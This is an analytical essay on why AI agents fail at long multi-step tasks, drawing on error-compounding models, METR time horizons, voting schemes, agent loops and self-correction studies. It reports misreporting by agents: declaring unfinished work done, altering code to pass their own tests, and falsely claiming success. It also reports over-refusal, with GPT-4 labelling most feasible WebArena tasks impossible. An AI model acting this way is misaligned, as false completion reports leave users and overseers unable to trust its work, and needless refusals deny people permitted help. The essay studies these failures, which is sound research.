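The argument assumes both that each token has a small chance of error and that errors are permanent. A commenter on the post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* objected that a model writing out its reasoning can make a wrong estimate, revise it and finish with the right answer, so the probability of error can fall as well as rise. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but says the open question is whether errors in real systems are independent and unrecoverable.

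There is good evidence that models can recover from many errors. When Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 to multiply four-digit numbers by two-digit numbers, most of its correct answers had a mistake somewhere in the working. Reasoning models write much more than their predecessors and get more answers right. This is a bigger problem for LeCun's argument, which gives the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct as (1 − e)ⁿ, where e is the chance of an error at each token. If e is fixed, longer answers should be less likely to be correct.

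His argument is stronger when applied to an agent's actions, some of which can't be reversed.

### Independence, equal difficulty and fatal errors

The size of the formula's error depends on which of its assumptions fails. The formula underestimates success when errors cluster in the same jobs. In an extreme case, an agent could get every step right in 95% of its jobs and every step wrong in the rest. Its average success rate per step would be 95%, and it would also complete 95% of 50-step jobs, while the formula predicts 7.7%.

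Unequal difficulty within a job has the opposite effect, making success less likely than the average step would suggest. If 49 steps each have a 99.9% success rate and one has a 50% rate, the average is 98.9%, which would give a 58% chance of completing all 50 steps. The actual chance is 48%. Making the 49 easy steps perfect would raise it only to 50%, but improving the hard step to 90% would raise it to 86%. The success of an agent like this depends far more on whether the job contains the hard step than on how many steps there are.

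Whether an error ruins the result depends on the task and how it is scored. An agent that looks up the founding years of ten museums with 95% accuracy gets all ten right about 60% of the time, but averages 9.5 correct. Many users would accept that table, though they could be misled if they relied on a wrong year. But a mistake in the list of museums can make several rows wrong at once.

Even so, pⁿ often describes results quite well. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared three shapes of decline across 10,664 runs of language models on tasks of varying length. A constant proportional loss per step, as in pⁿ, fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, the decline was shaped like a threshold or cliff, and strong models stayed nearly perfect up to some critical length. The kind of task mattered almost as much as the model.

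A constant p cannot produce a sudden drop in accuracy. If accuracy is 98% at 50 tokens, pⁿ predicts 92% at 200, whereas Raju and Netrapalli's formula gave 22%. An agent's success on short jobs can therefore be a poor predictor of its success on long ones, even when the steps look the same.

### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues wanted to know whether models fail at long tasks because they can't plan them or because they make mistakes while carrying them out, so they designed a task that requires no planning. The prompt lists 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model receives one of the words, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. Once the model reports a wrong total, that turn and all later ones count as failures.

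Nearly all the models tested this way got the first turn right. But when the models had to answer without written reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. A model with a constant 99% success rate would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. The models were almost perfect at looking up numbers and at adding pairs of numbers when they did each task separately, so they mostly had trouble keeping track of the total while doing both. The first turn barely tests this, since the total starts at zero.

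Accuracy on single turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, controlled how many of these were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when the history contained no errors, smaller models did worse than at the start, which suggests that the length of the text alone reduced their accuracy. The largest models, with over 200 billion parameters, stayed nearly perfect. But the models, including the largest, did worse the more errors the history contained. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They suspect that it happens because models are trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text, which after many mistakes is another mistake.

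Self-conditioning means that errors are not independent. This does not change the result of pⁿ, which counts a task as failed after the first error, but it hurts an agent that could still recover. The experiment did not include GPT-4, but Auto-GPT would have exposed it to the same risk by sending GPT-4's earlier replies back to it. A bug that Stevenic found caused Auto-GPT to send them twice.

Sinha and colleagues also searched another group's annotated records of failed agents for cases in which earlier mistakes led to repeated ones. They estimate that about 48% of failures on ALFWorld's household chores resembled self-conditioning, as did 33% on the shopping site WebShop and 20% on GAIA, a test for general assistants. They admit that judging individual steps on such tasks is subjective.

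Reasoning models largely escaped the problem. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models did equally well at turn 100 even if every earlier answer was wrong. In another test, Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once and searched for the largest number they could add up with at least 80% accuracy:

| Model | Additions in a single reply |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 |
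| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

Without written reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six. If pⁿ held exactly, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 9,750 additions. GPT-5 could have made more errors than that and corrected some of them, but we can't tell from the final total. The numbers can be added in any order, so the steps depend on each other less than they seem to, but the researchers found a similar benefit from reasoning when models multiplied a series of matrices.

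Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, found that reasoning models can also do worse on a step because it is part of a longer task. In his first experiment, Qwen3-8B worked through a chain of 24 or 48 small calculations, each using the result of the last. The first 24 were identical in both versions. The model got all 24 right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, and in 573 of 800 when another 24 followed. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, scored about 32 percentage points lower on the first 48 steps when the task had 96 steps instead of 48.

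Much of the loss came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which for Qwen3-8B added only 144 tokens. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value, its error rate returned to that of a short task. These are two small models doing arithmetic, so the size of the effect may not carry over to agents. But the result suggests that a step's success rate depends on the task it belongs to, and that dividing a task can make its steps easier as well as shorter.

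### A half-life for agents

It is hard to say how many steps a real job has. Writing a web page could count as one step or two hundred. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, avoided the question by measuring tasks by how long they take a person. He used data from METR, a research organisation that times human experts on mostly software tasks. METR also estimates each model's 50% time horizon, T₅₀, which is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

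Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human working time. Its success rate then declines like the number of atoms in a radioactive sample:

S(t) = 0.5^(t/T₅₀)

An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The formula is pⁿ with minutes in place of steps, and it gives the same answer however one divides the task. It also predicts the horizon for any other success rate q, which is T₅₀ × ln(q)/ln(0.5):

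| Required success rate | Horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | If the 50% horizon is two hours |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.322 | 39 minutes |
| 90% | 0.152 | 18 minutes |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 1.7 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.0014 | 10 seconds |

Ord found that this model, which has one adjustable number, fitted METR's results roughly as well as METR's own curve, which has two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. He considered the ratio of 0.25 close enough to the predicted 0.322, given the noise in the data. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

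The people METR timed fit the formula less well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. Under the formula, that would imply about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. People may be better at repairing failed subtasks. Ord also pointed out that the sample mixed people of different ability, which would flatten the curve even if each person had a constant failure rate.

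### GPT-5 near its horizon

GPT-5, which OpenAI released three months later, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to *tdko's shortform* on the forum LessWrong. With a constant failure rate, it would have succeeded on 88% of 25-minute tasks instead of 80%, so it was less reliable on short tasks than its performance on long ones implied.

The ratio alone is weak evidence. A reply in the same thread gives a 95% confidence interval of 8 to 65 minutes for the 80% horizon, and 44 minutes is well inside it. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), does report 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, where Ord's formula predicts about three times. But these figures depend on how one fits the curve. Zhao refitted METR's data with different weights, and his slope for GPT-5 implies a ratio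 of about 0.29, close to Ord's prediction. METR warned in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) that its estimates were becoming more sensitive to such choices as models solved more of its tasks.

Repeated runs of the same task provide better evidence. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If GPT-5 had had a 50% chance of success on every run, all six runs would have agreed on only about one task in 32.

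GPT-5 therefore did not have the same constant failure rate on all of these tasks. On most tasks near its 50% horizon, it either nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed. This looks more like the example with one hard step than the one with 50 equal steps. If each attempt had a 50% chance of success, ten attempts would almost always produce at least one success, but for a third of these tasks, more attempts would probably achieve nothing.

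Each task could still have a constant failure rate, as Ord noted in a footnote to his original proposal. Suppose that agents have a half-life of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and 8 hours on the other half. Overall, they would succeed 50% of the time at about 90 minutes and 80% of the time at about 20 minutes. The ratio of the 80% time to the 50% time is 0.22, well below the 0.322 that a single half-life would give, although every task has a constant failure rate. On eight-hour tasks, the agents would succeed 25% of the time, compared with 2.5% if all tasks had a half-life of 90 minutes.

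### Whether the failure rate changes during a task

In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers often use to describe how parts wear out:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ)

Here λ sets the time scale, and k determines whether the failure rate changes. If k is 1, the rate is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's. If k is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on, so an agent that gets through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second.

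Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. These estimates changed Ord's mind, and he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably do not have a constant failure rate. With k at 0.6, the 80% horizon would be about 0.15 times the 50% horizon.

The choice of curve matters most for users who need high reliability. The Weibull curve and METR's own curve fit the data about equally well, but the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as METR's. Ord concluded that these horizons are "deeply uncertain".

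Zhao showed that Hamilton's result doesn't establish that the failure rate falls within tasks. The curve combines tasks of different lengths, and a mixture of tasks with different constant failure rates can produce the same shape, as in the example with half-lives of 30 minutes and 8 hours. The curve is even compatible with a failure rate that rises during every task, because the agents' successes on long tasks come disproportionately from the easy ones.

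Repeated runs can narrow this down because they show how much tasks differ. Zhao used them and found no evidence of a falling rate in METR's data. For the five strongest models in the older of METR's two data sets, he found signs of a rising rate. This reading depends on the first half-hour of a long task being as hard as a half-hour task by itself, and his own experiment with chains of calculations shows that this can be false. To settle the matter, he recommends that testers record whether an agent is still on track at fixed points within a task, as well as whether it finishes.

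### A million moves without a mistake

One way to keep the success rate from falling as pⁿ is to correct each step before the next begins. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues at Cognizant AI Lab used this approach to solve the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi. Without correction, a model with 99.9% accuracy per move would have about a 1 in 10⁴⁵⁶ chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right.

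Their system, MAKER, asked for one move at a time. Each prompt contained the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model had to give the next move and the resulting position. The model was GPT-4.1-mini, a cheap one without extended reasoning. MAKER put the same question to it repeatedly until one answer was ahead of every other by k votes. If the model is right with probability p, which must be above one half, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the vote picks the right one with probability

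1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p at 99.9% and a lead of three votes, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion moves, so the chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right is about 99.9%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer task needs only slightly more votes per move. Assigning several moves to each prompt would cost far more, because the samples would have to match on a whole sequence of moves.

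Voting works only if the model's mistakes differ from one attempt to the next. To test this, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, and it got no move wrong both times. In the full task, however, a few positions were much harder than the rest for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The system also discarded any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or broke the required format. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones, apparently because the model's reasoning had gone wrong and it kept generating text.

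Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting barely helped Gemma 3 12B with its running total. Voting may have worked better for MAKER because it started each move from a short, fresh prompt, while all of Gemma's votes at a given turn were based on the same long history, including any mistakes in it. Gemma was also answering without written reasoning, and voting can't help when the right answer isn't the most common one.

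Meyerson and colleagues divided the puzzle for the model, making each step one move of one disk, and wrote the strategy into every prompt. They did this to separate carrying out a plan from thinking of one, and they note that language models often suggest the same strategy themselves. Dividing the puzzle was not enough by itself, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had still failed when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave it short stages without voting. But a weak model can be extremely reliable over a long task if someone divides the task well and the software corrects errors at each step. This counts against the idea that accumulating errors must limit an agent, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 could have done the same from the one-line goals that Auto-GPT's users typed.

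Most of those goals would also be difficult to vote on. A move in Tower of Hanoi has one correct answer in a fixed format, so a program can count matching replies. Ten attempts at a web design firm's home page would all be different, and several might be good. Models could instead discuss their answers, but messages between models can be persuasive and still wrong. For that reason, *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) excludes debate from its general theory of cross-checking, which includes MAKER's voting as one case.

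Meyerson and colleagues have begun to let agents do the decomposition too. In preliminary experiments on multiplying large numbers, some agents proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones and others voted on the proposals, repeating this until the pieces were small enough to solve. The researchers call the results promising. However, multiplication has a single right answer, which the first step towards a goal like "build a website" may not have.

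## Noticing mistakes and getting out of loops

An agent can make many mistakes and still finish a task if it corrects them as it goes. To do that, it has to detect that a step has failed, find the cause, choose a different approach, and know when the task is finished. An agent can have some of these abilities without the others.

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to look up a flight on Delta's website. At step 3 it selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure airport field, and at step 4 it typed "SEA" into the address bar. It noticed the problem at step 5, and at step 8 it reopened Delta's site to resume the query. If it had noticed only that no flights appeared, without working out where the letters had gone, it might well have made the same mistake again.

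An agent can misjudge whether it has finished a task. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) distinguishes premature termination, when the agent stops before it has met the task's requirements, from termination miss, when it keeps working after producing the final answer. The Auto-GPT agent that saved its campfire songs and then started over is arguably an example of termination miss.

### How a loop forms

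Dan Corin (2023), in *Auto-GPT*, logged a loop in about the simplest job one could give an agent, which was to find a healthy recipe and save it to a file. It went roughly like this:

1. The agent searched the web and opened a Food Network page with the question "Find a simple and healthy recipe".
2. The scaffold fetched the page, looked for an answer in its text, and returned a message that the text did not provide information on finding such a recipe.
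3. The scaffold built the next prompt from the goals, its record of earlier steps and an instruction to choose a command.
4. The agent still had no recipe and the site still looked promising, so it went back to the same site.

After a few rounds, the agent recommended a Tuscan vegetable soup and gave a link that did not work.

The loop can start at step 3 if the record of the failure is lost. Grootendorst's *Decoding Auto-GPT* describes a version in which GPT-4 summarized the stored history for each new prompt. The summary may include the agent's visit to Food Network but omit that nothing came of it, or the failed command may have dropped out of the context window. In either case, the new prompt is almost the same as the one that produced the command, and the model will probably produce it again.

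The loop can also start at step 4, when the record is there but the model misreads it. The message in Corin's run was easy to misread. A page can link to dozens of recipes without containing a sentence about "finding" one, so the problem was probably the question, not the page. In another session, an agent planning a dinner party got stuck because an article did not say which appetizers were easy and could be made in advance. Corin had never asked for that. The agent had made up the question and could have dropped it.

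### Lost memory, weak reasoning or too little feedback

In 2023, people offered three main explanations for the loops. Omar thought agents lost track of what they had already done, and Xiao mainly blamed weak decomposition and reasoning. Sequoia Capital's *Agents on the Brain* added that agents did not "take a step back" when they needed to, and that they could make up a step and get stuck because they received little outside feedback.

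Lost memory cannot explain every loop. In one of Corin's sessions, on investing, the agent chose the command for doing nothing. Corin then asked for some stock tickers worth buying. The agent replied that it first had to analyse the current portfolio, repeated its five-point plan word for word, and chose to do nothing again. Its reply mentioned the tickers, so it had clearly read his message. But none of Auto-GPT's commands gave it access to a portfolio, so it could not carry out the first item of its plan. It did not tell Corin this or change the plan.

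Newer agents also repeat steps that they can still see. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that one model made the same tool call, with identical arguments, at least three turns in a row in 12.4% of its runs. A second model did so in 28.9%. Three turns would normally fit easily in a current context window. The first model repeated its reasoning in only 3.6% of runs, so in most of its loops it must have worded its reasoning differently each time before making the same call.

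Some evidence suggests that weak reasoning is a cause of loops. *TIDE* (2026) found that larger models looped less and that loops correlated with overconfidence. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) cites work that attributes some loops in reasoning models to risk aversion, where the model avoids a harder action that would have been correct. An unchanging prompt also seems to matter. In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), a model had to open a mechanical puzzle box, and moderate noise in its observations correlated with fewer loops and more successes. This doesn't show that the noise prevented loops, but it is what we would expect if nearly identical prompts produce nearly identical actions.

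Weak reasoning is harder to separate from missing feedback, because a model needs less reasoning when the feedback identifies the error. The self-correction experiments help separate the two because they kept the model fixed and changed who checked its work.

### The "criticism" field

Auto-GPT did have a kind of check, since it required GPT-4 to include self-criticism in every reply. Grootendorst called the prompting method behind the reply format one of Auto-GPT's "superpowers".

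GPT-4's criticism of its plan was a weak check, mostly because GPT-4 wrote it in the same reply as the plan, before the scaffold had run the command and there was a result to criticise. GPT-4 also based the criticism on the same text that had led it to the plan. If that text contained a false claim, such as that the agent had already uploaded some files, GPT-4 would probably take it for granted in the criticism too.

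The criticism was identical in both turns in which Corin did nothing. It recommended "sound financial principles" and attention to the risks of investing, which would suit any turn of any job about money, but did not mention that the agent had just done nothing.

### GPT-4 marking its own answers

A separate review, after the answer, ought to be a fairer test of self-criticism. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had GPT-4 answer a question, review its answer, and then answer again. They used 200 questions each from GSM8K (school mathematics) and CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge), and 100 from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts. In a second version, they stopped the process as soon as the answer was right, using the answer key. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

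| | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |

Only nine of GPT-4's 200 first answers on GSM8K were wrong, so a review could fix at most nine answers but could introduce errors into the other 191. HotpotQA left far more room for improvement, but the score fell there too. More neutral instructions, which told a later version of GPT-4 that its answer might be right or wrong, did not raise the score either.

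The answer key prevents a model from changing a right answer to a wrong one, so the score can only go up. It also helps a lot on multiple-choice questions, because a model told that its answer is wrong can pick another. GPT-3.5 scored 75.8% on CommonSenseQA before review, 89.7% after review with the key, and 38.1% after one review without it.

Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, tested GPT-4 on a harder problem, colouring the points of a small network so that no two connected points shared a colour. GPT-4 solved 16 of 100 networks at the first attempt, but only one when it used a second prompt to criticise each colouring and then tried again, for up to 15 rounds.

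GPT-4 found a correct colouring at some stage in 40 of the 100 cases, but when prompted to check its answers, it did not recognise any of them as correct. In 39 cases it objected to pairs of points that did not conflict, then replaced the correct answer with a wrong one. The remaining correct answer came in the final round, too late to be rejected. In a separate test with 500 colourings, 118 of them correct, GPT-4 approved 30, of which five were correct, compared with about seven expected from picking 30 at random.

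A follow-up complicates this picture. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, added the block-stacking problems of Blocksworld and the Game of 24, in which one combines four numbers to make 24. They also replaced GPT-4 as the checker with a program that was always right. The table gives the percentage of 100 problems solved:

| Problem | One attempt | GPT-4 checks | Program says only "wrong" | Program names the first error | 15 fresh attempts, program picks |
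|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 |
| Blocksworld, disguised names | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 |

GPT-4 could sometimes correct its own work. Checking its own answers improved its score on plain Blocksworld, probably because it rejected only 15% of correct plans there, compared with 96% of correct colourings and 97% of correct plans with disguised names.

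The researchers concluded that the content of the feedback hardly mattered, because GPT-4 did about as well when it guessed 15 times and the program picked out a correct answer. That holds for three of the four problems, but on plain Blocksworld GPT-4 reached 68% with 15 fresh guesses and 87% with feedback that named its first error. GPT-4 could apparently use a good diagnosis when it understood the terms of the problem.

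### Reflexion and plan repair

In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) were much more optimistic about self-correction. Their agent attempts a task and, if it fails, writes a note on what went wrong and starts over with up to three such notes in its prompt. Over 12 trials, an agent running on GPT-3 completed 130 of 134 household chores in the text game ALFWorld. Without the notes, it stopped improving after six or seven trials.

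In one chore, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It saw the lamp on desk 1, took the mug from there, walked to desk 2, and tried to use the lamp. The game returned a message that nothing happened. The agent tried the same thing again, even though the failure was recorded one line above. Afterwards, it wrote in a note that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, but its actual mistake was going to the wrong desk. The note also recorded that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt, the agent went to desk 1, again took the mug first, and succeeded.

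In the runs that completed 130 chores, a hand-written rule caught loops, so the agent did not have to notice them itself. The rule ended an attempt if the agent repeated an action and got the same response for more than three cycles, or took more than 30 actions. The scaffold also reset the game between attempts, but actions such as sending an email or posting a tweet can't be reset this way.

GPT-4's results on programming are more relevant to Auto-GPT. It wrote tests for each function, ran them, and revised the code if they failed. On HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, this raised its score from 80% to 91%. Shinn and colleagues then removed parts of the method on 50 hard exercises in the language Rust:

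| Method | Solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 60% |
| Notes on mistakes, but no tests | 52% |
| Tests, but no notes | 60% |
| Both | 68% |

Each difference is only four exercises, so the exact sizes mean little, but the pattern agrees with the studies above. Without tests, GPT-4 could not tell whether its code already worked, and it damaged working programs.

A model's own tests can also mislead it. On MBPP, another set of Python exercises, the method lowered GPT-4's score from 80% to 77%. About 16% of the MBPP programs that passed GPT-4's own tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. The agent also made no progress on the shopping site WebShop, where its notes were unhelpful, and the researchers stopped after four trials.

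Valmeekam and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could repair its plans using feedback from VAL, a plan checker that could not be wrong. They used 50 problems that GPT-4 had failed in each of three domains. When a plan broke a rule, the scaffold sent GPT-4 the broken rule and asked for a new plan, up to 15 times. GPT-4 repaired 41 of the 50 Blocksworld plans, after fewer than four rounds on average, and 35 of the 50 plans for delivering parcels. In the third domain, where the actions had deceptive names, it repaired only five of 50.

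If those 50 Blocksworld problems were typical of the ones GPT-4 failed, it would have solved about 88% of the whole set with a checker, more than people solved without one.

### Where the error signal came from

These results are more consistent than their titles suggest. GPT-4 usually did better when it learned of errors from an external check, such as a compiler, a plan checker, the game or an answer key, and usually did worse when it had only its own review of its work. Huang and colleagues noted that Reflexion's gains on HotpotQA relied on comparing the agent's answers with the correct ones between attempts.

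An outside signal detected failures and indicated when the agent should stop, but GPT-4 still had to find another approach itself, and it mostly could not when names were disguised. So the experiments support Sequoia's explanation without ruling out Xiao's.

Auto-GPT received more outside feedback on some tasks than others. It could run Python files, so a faulty program would often produce an error message. But a web search returned ten links whether or not it was the right search, and writing a dull birthday card produced no feedback. In the last two cases, one would expect an agent to loop or make up its feedback, as Piltch's agent did.

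### Recovery in newer agents

Training tends to reinforce backtracking in reasoning models, because a model that notices a wrong turn and goes back reaches the correct answer, and so gets a reward, more often than one that carries on. GPT-4 had no comparable training, so the self-correction results above do not show the limits of models that have had it. Still, an agent cannot find out whether a button it clicked has worked by backtracking within a reply.

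The most direct measurements of recovery come from Duan and colleagues, who studied 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs. Agents recovered from 54.8% of their errors in desktop tasks without any help. In the arithmetic of repair, that would raise a 95% success rate per step to 97.7%, and the length of job that an agent finishes half the time from 13 steps to about 30. Recovery differed between models:

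| Model, on desktop tasks | Errors recovered |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 45.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.9% |

The gap between the two Claude models was the same size on tasks where all three models made errors, so easier tasks do not explain it. The study can't show how much of the gap came from training in backtracking rather than from other changes between the two models.

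On websites, an agent running on GPT-5 recovered from only 32.8% of its errors. That figure may be too low, because the recordings had no screenshots and the researchers counted a recovery only if they found evidence of it.

When agents visibly recognised an error, they typically did so about one step after making it. Fixing it usually took longer, and the time varied much more, up to 78 steps. Agents that recovered from all their errors completed 60.0% of their tasks. Those that recovered from only some completed 18.0%, which was no better than the 20.6% for those that recovered from none.

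After recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of those of other types. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents learn from the first recovery. But some of the difference must come from selection, because the types of error an agent has already fixed once are more likely to be easy ones.

Scaffolds have also become better at reporting errors to the model. According to *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), OpenAI's agent toolkit turns a failed tool call into a message to the model, and a plug-in for Google's toolkit retries the call up to three times with advice on what to reconsider. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) lists the limits that scaffolds now place on turns, retries, time and spending. These limits end a loop early, but they leave the task unfinished.

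### Declaring unfinished work done

Current agents have more trouble knowing when they have finished. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 real programming sessions, describes a developer who asked an agent to recheck a feature item by item. The agent reported that all ten items were complete and the feature worked. The developer tried it and immediately got an error because the database lacked a column the feature needed.

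Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, measured how common this is. They gave nine models long programming projects in 5 to 15 steps, each a request with a budget of two to four hours, and used hidden tests to grade every step. Then they examined a sample of the agents' final reports. Among the failed steps:

- In 52%, the agent reported that the step was complete and named no problem.
- In 26%, it named failing checks or missing features and stopped anyway, typically with about an hour left.
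- In 3%, it gave the time limit as a reason for stopping.
- In 19%, it ended without a final report.

When a model reported a step as complete without naming a problem, the report's reliability depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 failed 43% of its steps overall, but only 26% of the steps it reported this way. Grok 4.7 failed 86% overall and 82% of the steps it reported this way, so its reports were almost no help in judging whether the work was done.

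The agents usually stopped once their code passed the public tests or tests they had written themselves. Reflexion had the same weakness on MBPP. One agent, building a mail server, reversed the order of a command's arguments to match its own test, although the official standard was in its workspace. Another saw its program output "not a number" where the documentation required a zero. It accepted this because the older code did the same, and stopped with more than three hours left. In successful runs of the same steps, agents more often compared the program with something independent, such as an established test suite or the behaviour of the original software.

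*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes similar cases. In one, an agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its work and reported "Done", but it had uploaded to the wrong copy of the project. The test results were real, but the tests could not have caught this mistake.

*CodeActionBench* (2026) had agents control a robot by writing code and judge for themselves whether they had succeeded. In these small samples, an agent running on Astra wrongly reported success in 3 of its 20 failed attempts (15.0%), while Claude Opus did so in 34.2% of its failed attempts with one scaffold and 26.8% with another.

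Some models have the opposite problem. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tested agents in simulated environments. InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 episodes but failed to report it in 201 of them, mostly continuing to move around instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this only four times.

*Bounded Loops* (2026) proposes using a check that the agent cannot edit, rather than the agent's own judgment, to determine whether a task is finished. This is easy enough for a program with a thorough test suite, but for a web design firm's home page, someone would first have to write down what counts as finished. Auto-GPT's users generally left that to GPT-4.

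## Whether the model or the software around it was the limit

Premise 5 holds if a better model in Auto-GPT's loop would have helped more than better software around GPT-4. Researchers have since tested both changes, though rarely on the same tasks. They have also measured how often GPT-4 finished an ordinary job.

### Three tests from 2023

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) has 466 questions that are easy but tedious for a person, each with one short answer that a program can mark. One question is how many people enrolled in a clinical trial on acne and the bacterium *H. pylori*. The person who wrote it needed eight steps and eight minutes to find the answer on a government website. Level 1 questions usually take no more than one tool and five steps, Level 2 questions take several tools and five to ten steps, and Level 3 questions can take any number of tools and steps.

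One of the researchers worked at AutoGPT, and the team tested that program with GPT-4 as its model. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| | Level 1 (146 questions) | Level 2 (245) | Level 3 (75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1 | 2.6 | 0 |
| GPT-4 in Auto-GPT | 14.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| GPT-4 with plugins that a person chose | 30.3 | 9.7 | 0 |
| People | 93.9 | 91.8 | 87.3 |

Across all the questions, GPT-4 answered about 4% correctly alone, 5% in Auto-GPT and 15% with plugins, while people answered 92% correctly. Auto-GPT's web access, memory and loop therefore added about two correct answers out of 466. On Level 2, Auto-GPT got one question right, while GPT-4 without tools averaged six. The model was the same, so its reasoning can't explain that difference. Mialon and colleagues suspect the cause was the prompts and settings Auto-GPT used when it called GPT-4. Auto-GPT was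 also slower than people, taking 7.6 minutes on a Level 1 question compared with their 6.8.

Plugins were add-ons that let ChatGPT browse the web, read files or run code. The researchers picked them by hand for each question, whereas Auto-GPT left the choice of tools to GPT-4. With better software and a little human help, GPT-4 scored three times as high as it did in Auto-GPT, but it still failed about six questions out of seven. The human score is slightly inflated, because the researchers repaired or dropped questions on which people disagreed.

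For *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built a working online shop, discussion forum, code-sharing site and store-management system, and wrote 812 tasks for them. In one task, the agent has to find Pittsburgh's art museums in Wikipedia, plan a short route between them on a map, and add the route to a file in a code project, which a program then checks. GPT-4 completed 14.41% of the tasks. Five computer science students completed 78.24% of a sample of 170, averaging under two minutes per task, and half of their failures were slips such as giving a distance instead of a time.

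GPT-4 at first scored only 11.70%. A few of the tasks are impossible, so the prompt included an instruction to stop if a task appeared impossible, and GPT-4 labeled 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible. The researchers got the higher score by deleting that instruction.

The third test, *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), consists of 2,294 issues, which are users' bug reports and feature requests, from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. The model has to change the project's code so that a set of tests passes. The average project has 438,000 lines of code, and the average fix edits 33 of them. There is no human score, but programmers had already fixed every issue.

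In this test, a search program picked out files that looked relevant, and GPT-4 wrote its whole change in one go without running anything, so it was not working as an agent. GPT-4 Turbo fixed 1.31% of the issues this way. On a random quarter of the issues, the researchers gave the June 2023 version of GPT-4 exactly the files that needed editing, and it fixed 1.3%. When they cut those files down to the lines around the edit, it fixed 3.4%. Finding the right place to edit was therefore only part of the difficulty, though few programmers would do well either if they could not run their code.

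### Auto-GPT with different models

Yang, Yue and He (2023), in *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*, kept Auto-GPT and changed the model inside it. They used 50 WebShop purchases and 134 ALFWorld chores. The figures are percentages of tasks completed:

| | WebShop | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-GPT with GPT-4 | 24.0 | 48.5 |
| Auto-GPT with Claude | 14.0 | 8.2 |
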